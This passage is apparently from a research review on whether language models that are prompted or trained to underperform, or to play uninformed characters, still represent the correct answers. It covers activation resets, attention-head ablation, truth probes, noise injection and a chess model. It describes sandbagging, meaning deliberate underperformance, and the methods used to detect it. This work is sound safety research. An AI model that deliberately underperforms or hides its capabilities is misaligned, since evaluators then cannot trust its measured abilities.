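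A successful reset doesn't identify a single place where the model stores its intention to fail. Tan and colleagues note in their first paper that earlier work had found that editing along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't otherwise use that direction. The later layers respond to several kinds of edits, including one along the difference between two average states.

When the researchers in the follow-up computed the shift from one labelled question, it mostly taught the model to answer with that question's letter. One of the locked Qwen models then gave the same letter on 65 of 100 new questions. A shift that favours one letter can't produce a score of 85% on a test whose correct letters vary, so the shift computed from 40 questions must allow the model to use its own knowledge.

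A direction that separates two kinds of run may also have no effect on the output. In an informal, unreviewed test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one direction separated prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as ordinary use, even with new wordings. When the model had been told to fail, pushing its internal states along this direction changed its accuracy by less than two points, and random directions changed it by as much. But the pushes were weak, and recognising a test is different from intending to fail it. Another informal test, on Gemma 2 2B, had a small positive result. Removing one direction from the attention output at layer 12 raised accuracy on 40 questions from 47.5% to 57.5%, a gain of only four answers. Accuracy under an honest prompt was 62.5%.

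### Attention heads in larger models

Tan and colleagues used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off attention heads in Mistral-24B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B. To choose the heads, they recorded each head's output at the last position of the input over 400 questions, measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together, and kept the strongest quarter of the pairs as links. They sorted the heads into groups that were closely linked under an honest prompt, then counted how many of those links remained under a prompt instructing the model to answer wrongly.

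Links within the groups became rarer in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. Prompts to answer at random or to refuse did not produce a comparable drop in the two models where they were tested.

Turning off the heads that lost the most links raised accuracy when the models were told to fail. Mistral-24B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 24% to 53%, compared with 22% when the same number of random heads were turned off. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 27% to 65%, and was 27% with random heads off.

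This intervention has an advantage over a reset because it brings in nothing from an honest run. It only removes the output of some heads at the last position. The states over the words of the question stay the same as in the failing run, and they still support the right answer much of the time. The instruction to fail therefore can't have ruined the model's reading of the question.

It is unclear whether the heads act before or after an answer has formed, because the method ranks heads by lost links and doesn't single out a layer. Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not established a concrete causal relationship between the network changes and sandbagging.

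The method also does not transfer well to trained locks. On Mistral models with a password lock or circuit breaking, switching off the selected heads added at most 1.4 points to what other methods of drawing out the answers achieved. Niyigaba and colleagues chose those heads without access to the password, which makes the task harder. The parts of a model that respond to an order to fail may differ from the parts that training changes to create a lock.

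### What restored accuracy can establish

Suppose a reset after layer 14 of 28 raises accuracy from 2% to 87%. Then the weights must hold the capability, and the layers up to that point must have preserved whatever the later layers needed to find the answer.

The reset doesn't show that the model had found the right answer by layer 14, or that it would have found it without the reset. Half of the layers come after that point, and they can compute the answer once they receive the honest value. Similarly, a grandmaster who follows a crude rule in order to lose will play a strong move if someone tells her to stop pretending, but she may not have found that move beforehand.

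A model locked to give the same letter every time, such as C, may ignore the question entirely, yet recovery was about as high in these models as in models that avoided the right answers. Recovery can therefore be high whether the locked model never worked out the right answer, worked it out but didn't use it, or used it to avoid answering correctly.

Later resets are more informative because they leave the model fewer layers in which to work out an answer. One of the locked Mistral models always gave the same letter when the cue was present, yet a reset worked at every layer from 10 to 29. Only three layers remain after layer 29, and the same model appears to settle its answer around layer 16 in its honest run. The best explanation is that the locked model still formed the right answers but didn't use them when it gave its one letter.

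In the prompted runs, by contrast, no reset worked after layer 19 in Qwen, 16 in Llama or 14 in Mistral. If the right answer had been present in the late layers but suppressed in a way that depends on this direction, a late reset should have recovered it. Suppression could still depend on something else, and the follow-up gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Still, the failure of late resets makes early diversion the more likely explanation for these prompts.

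### How far the two accounts conflict

Even if the instruction diverts a prompted model early, the model must still identify the right option at least sometimes. The three models scored 2%, 14% and 7%, too far below chance for models that never identified it. Dingeto's readout also suggests that information about the right option is available inside such runs.

"Forming an answer" can refer both to identifying the right option and to settling on the letter to output. An intention to fail could be present by layer 14, and the model could then identify K as the right symbol and choose a letter based on both. That choice would still depend on the right answer, even though the right letter was never the leading candidate and so never had to be overturned.

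This is close to the "estimate, then negate" account that Campbell and colleagues gave for Llama-2-70B-chat. Their account is consistent with the early diversion that Tan and colleagues describe if the model reverses its estimate of the truth rather than a word it was about to say.

The main disagreement is over whether the right letter or word ever becomes the leading candidate for the output, so that late layers have to suppress it. The evidence seems to differ by task. Rana found that the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suppress a word that the prompt forbids. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B can no longer return to the right letter after layer 19 of 28. If both results are right, one prompt can divert the model early, while another can make the same model suppress a word late.

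A plausible reason is that "Do not say Paris" forbids one word and leaves the rest of the model's usual processing unchanged, so a late correction is enough, while an order to pick a wrong option changes which letter the model should choose in the first place. Training can apparently produce either pattern, since the resets work early in some locked models and only at the very end in others.

### A measurement that would decide

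A direct test would be to plot accuracy by layer, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did, for a model told to answer wrongly. If the model suppresses a finished answer, accuracy should climb well above 25% and then fall below it. If the instruction diverts the model early, accuracy should stay near 25% and then drop straight to 2%.

Deng found errors in the logit lens, so a better version would use Deng's own check. It would copy the state at the last position from each layer of the failing run into a neutral prompt that only asks the model to report a letter. Under late suppression, states from some middle layer would make the neutral run report the right letter, and states from later layers would make it report a wrong one. Under early diversion, no layer's state would make the right letter the most likely answer.

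Researchers could also block attention to the words of the instruction from a certain layer onward. If the model still fails when layer 20 and all later layers can't attend to those words, either the instruction has already had its effect before layer 20, or the model has copied it to other positions in the text. Also resetting those other positions would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

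If the model usually replaces each right letter with the same wrong one, no method can distinguish a state that represents the right answer from one that represents its usual replacement. Researchers could check by tabulating which wrong letters the model gives for each right one. If it replaces A with B, C and D about equally often, for example, this problem does not arise.

### Orders to fail and ignorant characters

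None of these experiments asked a model to play someone who doesn't know the answer. Tan and colleagues' failing prompt describes a speaker who hides what it knows, and their honest prompt describes an expert. Their direction therefore mixes the effect of the order to fail with the effect of the expert persona, and they didn't measure the two separately. One of Niyigaba and colleagues' control prompts did use a persona, but it was a knowledgeable teacher. That prompt changed the links between heads by at most 0.12 points.

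A researcher could compute the direction between an expert and a ten-year-old in the same way, but recovery would be harder to measure. Suppose the model gets 95% right as the expert and 70% as the child. With 100 questions, an error of four points in the accuracy after the reset is normal, and it would change $R$ by 0.16. If the gap were 90 points instead of 25, the same error would change $R$ by only 0.04. The experiment would need many more questions, or only questions the model reliably gets wrong as the child.

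Even a perfect reset might only switch the model from the child persona to the expert in one step, which would show where in the run the model takes the persona into account. Because the shift is the same for every question, it couldn't show how the model determines which answers this particular child would know.

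## What a model represents as true while it plays a character

A model told to fail is playing a speaker who knows the right answer and hides it, but many weak characters believe their wrong answers. If someone had asked Charles Darwin in 1882 how light crosses empty space, he would probably have said, sincerely, that it travels as waves in a substance called the luminiferous aether, an idea physicists later abandoned. A model playing Darwin has to give the same answer. Its internal states might still represent the claim as false, or the persona prompt might change that representation as well as the output.

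Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters. Ten are historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, like the one about the aether, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as errors that scholars had already corrected by then. Because all 240 are false, a change that affects falsehoods in general should shift both sets equally. If role-play makes the character's own beliefs look truer inside the model, the first set should shift toward true relative to the second.

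The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 plain factual statements, half of them true, in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They then put each test statement in the user's turn and read the model's state at the statement's last token.

### What a persona prompt changes

The simplest way to create a character was a system prompt that gave the character's name, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. With this prompt, Llama answered five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, and another model judged every answer to be the character's. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, Llama averaged 59 on a scale from 0 (an ordinary assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

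To see whether the truth probe's scores also changed, Sturgeon and colleagues computed

$$G = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in score that the persona prompt produces for one set of false statements. At layer 56 of Llama, $G$ was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. So the prompt did affect the two sets differently, in the direction of the character's beliefs.

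The +0.86 is a difference between two changes in raw probe score. The scores are log-odds, which have no fixed end points, so the figure doesn't mean that claims moved most of the way from false to true. Both changes can also be falls, so a positive difference doesn't show that the probe rated the character's false beliefs as truer than before. At layer 30, where the study reports the changes separately, the prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement. The false claims that the character believed fell the least, by 0.91, while the false claims that it rejected fell by 1.88.

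For comparisons between methods, the researchers mostly use a calibrated scale,

$$c = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}},$$

where $s$ is the raw score and the two averages come from statements known to be false and true. An average falsehood scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. For Qwen, the study gives the effect of the persona prompt in these units. $G$ is only +0.033, and it is positive for just nine of the 15 characters.

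The choice of units matters a lot. In another condition, the prompt never named the character but included 32 questions and answers with autobiographical facts. Qwen's $G$ in that condition was +1.18 in raw units but only +0.033 on the calibrated scale, although the two calculations also differ in some details.

If a prompt made a model represent the world as Darwin saw it, the model should represent facts he couldn't have known as less true. Layer 30 of Llama showed no clear sign of this. Scores for modern truths fell by 1.73, and scores for truths that people of the character's era accepted fell by almost as much, 1.61. The prompt also didn't lower scores significantly more for truths that the era rejected than for truths that it accepted.

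The results at layer 30 deserve less weight than those at layer 56. The probe was trained on plain text, so the researchers checked whether it still worked with chat formatting around the statements. At layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but between layers 24 and 30 its performance fell to chance.

A model could play Darwin without changing what it represents as true if its states also carried information about what Darwin would say. Sturgeon and colleagues found some evidence of such information. They trained a probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. However, the probe may partly have learned to recognise outdated science, and the study doesn't test whether the model uses this direction when it answers as Darwin.

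### Characters made by training

The researchers also changed the models' weights. In the lightest method, they fine-tuned a model on 300 questions with answers in character. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model answers questions according to that description, and the model in training learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. It then trains further on self-descriptions written in character.

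For comparison, the study includes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated matters too. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from 0%.

The table gives the main results for Llama. The rise is measured on the calibrated scale, where +1 would take an average falsehood to the level of an average truth. To test whether a model stands by a false claim, the researchers put the claim in the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the claim.

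| Change to the model | Rise towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the average rating for staying in character on open questions to 87, from 59 with a prompt alone. But it hardly changed how the model represented the false claims, and when challenged, the model often retracted them while still speaking as the character.

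When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the same models defended it 65% of the time. Darwin would have been about equally confident in the true claims and the false ones, so a faithful Darwin shouldn't give up the false ones so much more readily. This difference is a leak of modern knowledge into the character's behaviour, and it is probably better evidence than the probe that this knowledge affects what the character says.

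Character training had a larger internal effect. On the calibrated scale at layer 56, with a new probe trained for each changed model, falsehoods the character believes rose by 0.201 more than falsehoods it rejects. In-character fine-tuning produced no such gap at that layer (−0.029). The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A trained character can therefore differ internally from a prompted one even when both talk convincingly.

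How much deeper is uncertain, because the three rises in the table aren't measured in quite the same way. The +0.124 figure comes from layer 30, and elsewhere the paper describes it as a gap between believed and rejected claims. The emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56 and concerns claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

The size of the gap after character training also depends on the probe. It shrinks from 0.201 to about 0.04 with the original model's probe, but grows to 0.39 with the original direction and a new calibration. The rise after emergent misalignment is more robust, since it is larger with the original probe than in the table.

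Emergent misalignment might also have shifted the probe's readings more because it involved more training. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace in character, as many as in the medical-advice set. On the probe, the false claims of her era rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the claims about atrocities after emergent misalignment. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, though this test used only one character.

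The defence rates are hard to interpret. Character training produced slightly more defence than emergent misalignment despite a smaller rise in probe scores. The misaligned models also often defended false claims on harmless subjects, where probe scores had barely changed. The researchers attribute this to a general rigidity. Among the models with in-character fine-tuning, the two measures agreed to some extent. These models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

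### How far the probe can be trusted

A truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their figures support the concern. After in-character fine-tuning of Llama, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale, a rise of only 0.05. They must therefore have averaged about 0.38 in the original model, which wasn't playing a character. Claims that educated people once accepted seem to score fairly high on the probe whether or not a character believes them.

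Probes also tend to fail in conditions that differ from their training. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that probes for deception or sycophancy often transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Restricting the probes to a few directions that separate harmful characters from harmless ones helped in most cases. A persona prompt differs considerably from the plain statements that the truth probes were trained on, so those probes may also have failed, although this study doesn't show that they did.

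Another limit is that the researchers supplied the claim about the aether. In the main experiment, the user makes the claim before Darwin replies. The researchers also tested a version that put the statements in the model's own turn, and they report no significant change in the results, but they supplied the claim there too. A model may register that the claim is false when it reads it, and still produce Darwin's answer to an open question without first working out the modern answer.

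### When the model has already taken a side

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report what looks like the opposite result. They replayed finished conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and read the model's state at the word "Yes" or "No". They measured

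$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a probe's score for factuality, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. The margin is positive if true answers generally look more factual.

After the chakra conversation, it was negative for questions about chakras and roughly unchanged for basic science. The model's answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

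The probe might have tracked the answer the conversation called for rather than the truth. An early version did this, reversing when the prompt announced "opposite day" and asked for opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the probe's training, but it still reversed on chakras.

The researchers link the reversal to role-play. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A lasting change in what the model knows would not reverse each time the speaker changed. The change in the margin was much smaller after the model had only written a science-fiction story.

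The position of the statement can't fully explain why this study and that of Sturgeon and colleagues disagree, since the Darwin results also held in the model's own turn. A more likely reason is that the assistant in the chakra conversation keeps asserting the claims that the test questions are about, while the Darwin prompt identifies the speaker and mostly leaves his opinions to the model. The studies also used different models and topics. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have a prompted Darwin defend the aether over several turns and read the truth probe after each one.

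It is also unclear whether the reversal affects the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues read the state after the answer was already in place, so they couldn't test whether the state had caused it. Yang and colleagues found that the truth direction turns in a similar way in models told to lie, but their study didn't settle whether this affects the answer either.

### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who isn't

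In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's states keep track of the truth while a character gets it wrong. They fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make one systematic error if it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if it is the correct result with one added to the first digit.

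The researchers trained probes on Alice's runs and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They then computed the share of a gap that the probe closes, a measure similar to recovery but using AUROC instead of accuracy.

The floor of the gap is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained to predict the truth in Alice's runs. The best method closed 89% of the gap. A probe trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones reached an AUROC of 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

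Some of Bob's errors depend on the right answer. For example, to check whether a result is the correct sum with one added to its first digit, a model more or less has to work out the correct sum, so finding the truth in those runs is unsurprising. On another task, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob answers based on whether the second contains a word such as "not". A probe still closed 86% of the gap on hard questions, so the model apparently worked out how the sentences were related even though Bob's rule didn't require it.

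This is stronger evidence than a high score on the sums, but the training may have encouraged this result. The models were trained to play both characters on the same kinds of question, so a shared early stage that works out the truth would have been useful. A general model given a one-line persona prompt has not had this training.

The probes' outputs usually matched the truth in the middle layers, but some matched Bob's answers in later layers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also tries to recover hidden knowledge, but it trains a second persona inside the model to report that knowledge instead of using an outside probe.

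### A single word in the persona prompt

Reading a model's internal state can't show how a character's description affects the answer. To study this in prompted characters, Poonia and Jain used activation patching, mainly in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared 16 kinds of student, including good, bad and dumb students and students of different races, on about 14,000 exam questions.

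On questions that one student got right and another got wrong, they copied the output of one layer part from the first student's run into the second's and measured

$$\Delta_r = \Delta s_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta s_k,$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in an option's score. This counts a patch as helpful if it lowers the wrong options as well as if it raises the right one.

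The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention layers from 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP, patching only the position of the word that described the student had almost as much effect as patching every position. None of the early MLPs affected the output directly. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn a word such as "bad" into richer information about the character, which the middle attention layers pass on to the rest of the computation.

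This order fits early diversion better than a correction in the last layers. But the right answer was on average only about 0.27 percentage points less probable for students with a negative description than for those with a positive one. A difference that small can usually change an answer only when two options are nearly tied. The patches may therefore explain how a word changes a close decision, but not how a model could get a question wrong when it would normally give the right answer a high probability. A bad student is also a vague character, and the prompt doesn't mention anything the student doesn't know.

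### Believing something false and lacking a skill

Darwin's belief in the aether is a single statement, so a probe can check whether a model playing him represents it as false. A child character who can't multiply 347 by 28 may not believe anything false about the result, so there is no statement to check until someone proposes an answer. Even then, a model can't reliably tell that 9,716 is right without doing at least some of the multiplication.

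Prompts also affect the two kinds of character differently. Llama 3.3 70B spoke as Darwin every time, but when Balog and Bakken told it to play a below-average fifth-grade reader, it still got about 96% of the questions right. They also report that more capable models imitated the pupils less faithfully.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026), a proposal for simulating students, offers an explanation. A model told to act as a weak student is being asked to suppress its knowledge, but a model told to predict what a particular student will do next has to use it, because it needs the correct solution to judge where the student will go wrong. Playing Darwin may be more like prediction, since his books and his period supply definite opinions for the model to reproduce. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly suggest that models already contain historical characters as roles that a prompt can select. A weak reader, by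 contrast, is defined mostly by their mistakes, and a short description doesn't specify where they make them.

So we can't assume the result for Darwin also holds for a novice. No published study seems to have probed a language model for the right answer while it plays a novice. The closest experiment uses a chess program.

### A chess model that plays beginners

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that reads a chess position instead of text. It predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, mistakes included. The rating affects the attention layers, while the final layer, which scores the possible moves, is the same for every rating.

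The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They varied the rating while keeping the board and the weights fixed. At each of 11 rating levels, they trained linear probes to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a certain piece is under threat. If Maia-2 represented less chess knowledge when playing as a beginner, these probes should do worse at low ratings.

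Probes of Maia-2 averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical fact their accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, with a modest loss. Maia-2 seems to represent a threat about equally well when it plays someone who will ignore the threat.

A fact can be readable from the model's states but useless for choosing a move, so the researchers tested whether those states could also produce better moves. For each of 71 board facts, they retrained only the final layer to output the best move. In the lowest band of ratings, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the layer had trained only on states from the highest rating. The final layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so the beginner's states must already have held nearly everything needed to pick the move.

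Jiao and colleagues checked whether retraining had made the final layer better at chess in general by using each retrained layer on positions that involved other facts. The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on these positions, so they hadn't become stronger in general. Each may still have learned one narrow habit, such as moving a piece that is under attack. In that case, the model represented the threat while playing the beginner but never identified the reply. The experiment is good evidence that the relevant knowledge was present, but weaker evidence that the model had found the best move and then discarded it.

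The team also amplified internal features associated with each board fact, leaving the final layer unchanged. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, while the probes' accuracy hardly changed. Strengthening the existing information was therefore enough to improve many moves. Neither intervention shows at which step the rating weakens the play, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim to have found that step.

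Maia-2 is a useful comparison because chess ratings measure skill precisely and a program can check every fact about the board. But Maia-2 learned from human games labeled with the players' ratings and takes ratings as a separate input, while a language model has to infer a novice's limits from a sentence or two. Jiao and colleagues leave language models to future work, and note that telling a model to act at a certain level doesn't guarantee that it will.

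The 172 facts also describe only the current board. They leave out plans that depend on working through several moves in sequence, which is the part of a strong player's skill that could most easily go unused when the model plays a beginner.

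## Tasks in which the answer is never worked out

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one-letter or one-word answers, which a model can work out in a single pass through its layers. A long proof, a computer program or a detailed plan takes more steps than one pass allows. If the model never writes those steps while in character, it never reaches the right answer, so its later layers have nothing to suppress. These tasks best support the claim that playing a weak character stops a capability from operating, or leaves it idle in the sense defined earlier.

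### A sum with three steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short chains of equations such as

$$A = 1 + B, \quad B = 2 + C, \quad C = 1 + 2; \quad A = {?}$$

The solution takes three additions in a fixed order: C is 3, so B is 5, so A is 6. Attention reaches only backwards, so the states over "A = 1 + B" can't hold the answer, because nothing up to that point gives the value of B. None of the three values can be computed before the third equation. From there, one layer could add 1 and 2 to get C, a later layer could use C to get B, and a still later one could use B to get A. In principle, all three values could be present before the model writes anything, if the early steps leave enough layers for the rest.

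To see whether this happens, Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes for each value at every layer and position in Qwen2.5-7B. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its steps, which is called chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. The table gives the best probe accuracy before and after the model starts writing, over many problems of this form.

| Value | Additions needed | Before any step is written | While the model writes |
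|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18% | 100% |

Each probe exceeded 90% accuracy only in the written equation that states the value, such as "B = 5". The 18% for A is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit. In a variant of the task, the question also contained an equation like C = 4 + 5 that the answer didn't depend on. The probes' accuracy for that value never exceeded 44%, although the model can add 4 and 5. Even when it isn't playing a character, the model seems not to compute a sum that the answer doesn't need.

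*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the low scores. A digit copied from the question leaves a clear trace at the end of the prompt, visible when comparing prompts that differ only in that digit. Yet an ordinary probe read the digit at most 52% of the time, even after training on about 45,000 questions. Middling scores are also ambiguous, since the 51% for C may come from traces of the 1 and the 2 even if the model never added them.

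Merin therefore intervened on a two-step version of the task, in which Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without writing any steps. It got 69% right. For problems it answered correctly, Merin replaced the whole state at all five positions between the intermediate sum and the token just before the answer, using states from a problem with a different intermediate result. If the model had been carrying that result forward by itself, the answer should have changed to match. It did in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing one of the original digits at its own position changed the answer to match in 88 to 90%.

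A further test did not rule out a weak early version of the answer, or of something close to it, in about 8% of pairs. But the original digits kept affecting the answer until layer 23 of 28, so this model seems to compute the sum late in the forward pass and at the very end of the prompt.

Recall of facts works differently, because the model can do two steps of it within one pass. Merin asked the same model for the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never wrote the country's name, but replacing the information about the country at the city's position with information about another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. A single addition can also happen within one pass. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can recover the correct result when a model is given an isolated addition. So in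 the three-step problem, Qwen2.5-7B could well have C before it writes anything, but there is little sign that it has B or A.

Now suppose the model plays a pupil who confuses adding with multiplying and writes "C = 2". At that step the model may have worked out the right result, 3, and suppressed it. But it can then write the pupil's next lines, "B = 4" and "A = 5", without working out the correct values, 5 and 6. Kudo and colleagues give some reason to expect that it doesn't work them out. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the model's internal states over the written steps with states from another problem changed the final answer, while replacing those over the question had little effect. They didn't study characters, so this is only a prediction about the pupil. If it holds, suppressing one result near the start of a long proof could keep the model from working out any of the correct results after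 it.

### How much fits into one pass

Small models do much better when they write out their steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B gets 85% right when it reasons in writing and 9% when told to give only the number. Qwen 2.5 7B drops from 90% to 20%. A model playing a character who gives only a number would therefore lose most of its score, without having to find the right answers and reject them.

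The strongest models can do far more in one pass. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 84% and GPT-6 Astra 97% of the problems in GSM1k, another set of school word problems. If Astra played a child who blurts out a wrong number, it might well have worked out the right one first. The possibilities would then be the same as for the symbol for potassium.

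Harder tasks still seem to need written reasoning. Without it, Astra correctly answered 31% of the sudoku questions and 15% of the KenKen puzzles (a kind of arithmetic sudoku). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* turns such results into a single figure, which is how long a human typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The figure is about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and very roughly 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Astra scored almost perfectly on many of the tests, so its estimate includes ten hypothetical longer tests with an assumed score of zero. If a model plays a character who doesn't reason in writing, it has no answer to suppress on tasks that it can't solve without writing. Which tasks these are depends on the model, and there are fewer of them as models improve.

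Programs are a slightly different case. Astra solved 79% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, without reasoning first. The model may have chosen a method before writing the first line, but the program itself, with its particular variables and loops, does not exist until the model writes it.

### Adding noise to a model that underperforms

The clearest sign that models told to be weak don't work out the answer comes from a method for detecting sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added a small random number to every weight in a model, gave the model a multiple-choice test, and repeated this with larger and larger numbers.

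Random changes almost never make a model better at science, so an honest model's score should only fall. A sandbagging model's low score is different because it depends on the model both having the knowledge and following the order to fail. If the noise happens to disrupt the second before it damages the first, the score goes up, until stronger noise ruins both. This doesn't happen with every set of random numbers, so the researchers drew five sets for each measurement. They compared the best score $m$ at any noise level with the score $b$ without noise:

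$$\xi = \frac{m}{b}.$$

The ratio can't fall below 1, because the unchanged model is one of the cases compared. Across five models and three tests, it was between 1.00 and 1.07 with an honest prompt and between 1.18 and 10.3 with a prompt to underperform.

A high ratio on such a test doesn't always mean that the model has started using its knowledge. Where the ratio was 10.3, the original score must have been below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. If the noise had only made the model pick letters at random, the score would still have risen to about 25%, a ratio of at least 2.5. All the main tests also had single-letter answers, so they couldn't show whether a model was skipping work. Tice and colleagues call testing on mathematics and programming an important next step, and warn that the effect may be weaker there.

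An informal, unreviewed replication posted on a forum took that step with one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 350 GSM8K problems. The prompt told the model to be much less capable at maths than normal, but also to reason step by step before answering. The model mostly gave only a number. Some random draws of the noise raised the score, and the score was strongly correlated with how often the model reasoned before answering. Random guessing can't explain much of this improvement, because a random number is almost never the answer to a word problem.

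The most natural reading is that the low scores came largely from missing steps, which the noise sometimes restored. But the evidence is a correlation in a single small model, and small changes to the prompt strongly affected whether the model underperformed at all. The model also failed in other ways. In a problem about a sea monster that surfaces once every hundred years, it wrote out plenty of reasoning but calculated as if the monster surfaced every year. This could have been a deliberate mistake or an ordinary one.

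Researchers could separate missing steps from suppression by adding a control, an honest prompt that asks only for the final number. If the model scores about as well playing the weak character as it does in the control, the missing steps can explain the whole loss. If it scores clearly worse, the character must also be affecting answers that the model could have reached in one pass.

### A librarian asked to write code

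Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, found that a character can withhold work even if the prompt never describes it as weak. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, five times each, with either no character or one of three characters. One was Linnea, a research librarian, whose prompt spent several paragraphs on her life and background but didn't mention code or tell her to refuse anything.

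Of Opus's 60 replies as Linnea, 12 contained no code. In one of them, she offered to find some books on data structures. Opus's share of tests passed fell from 0.92 without a character to 0.67 as Linnea. GPT-5.5 wrote the code in every reply except one that hit the length limit, and its share fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

The 12 replies without code scored zero. If they would otherwise have scored as well as Opus normally does, they account for about three quarters of the drop. For these replies, a program that would have passed the tests probably never existed in any form. Parts of it might have, since some of the tasks were to fix a bug, and a model may notice a bug while reading the file.

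The other 48 replies averaged about 0.84. In most of them, Linnea said she was a librarian, not a developer, and then wrote code that mostly worked. Linnea is supposed to be unable to program, so this is a large leak of the model's ability into the character. Playing her led the model not to use its coding ability in a fifth of all the replies, and had little effect on that ability in the rest.

Salomon and colleagues noticed the refusals only when reading the replies, so they call the result exploratory and say it needs a planned replication. The result is based on one character and two models. The difference in the number of tests the two models passed also wasn't statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for the small number of tasks.

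### Supplying what a direct answer lacks

If a model that answers directly hasn't worked out the answer, then supplying the missing information should help, but a general push shouldn't. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested a similar idea without asking the models to play characters. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks with two prompts, one asking for written reasoning and the other for the answer alone.

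For each question, they went through the written reasoning token by token. They copied the late-layer state at each token into the last position of the direct prompt and checked whether the model now answered correctly. For Llama this worked with about 17% of the states. They averaged the states that worked into $c^+$ and those that failed into $c^-$, and formed the direction

$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

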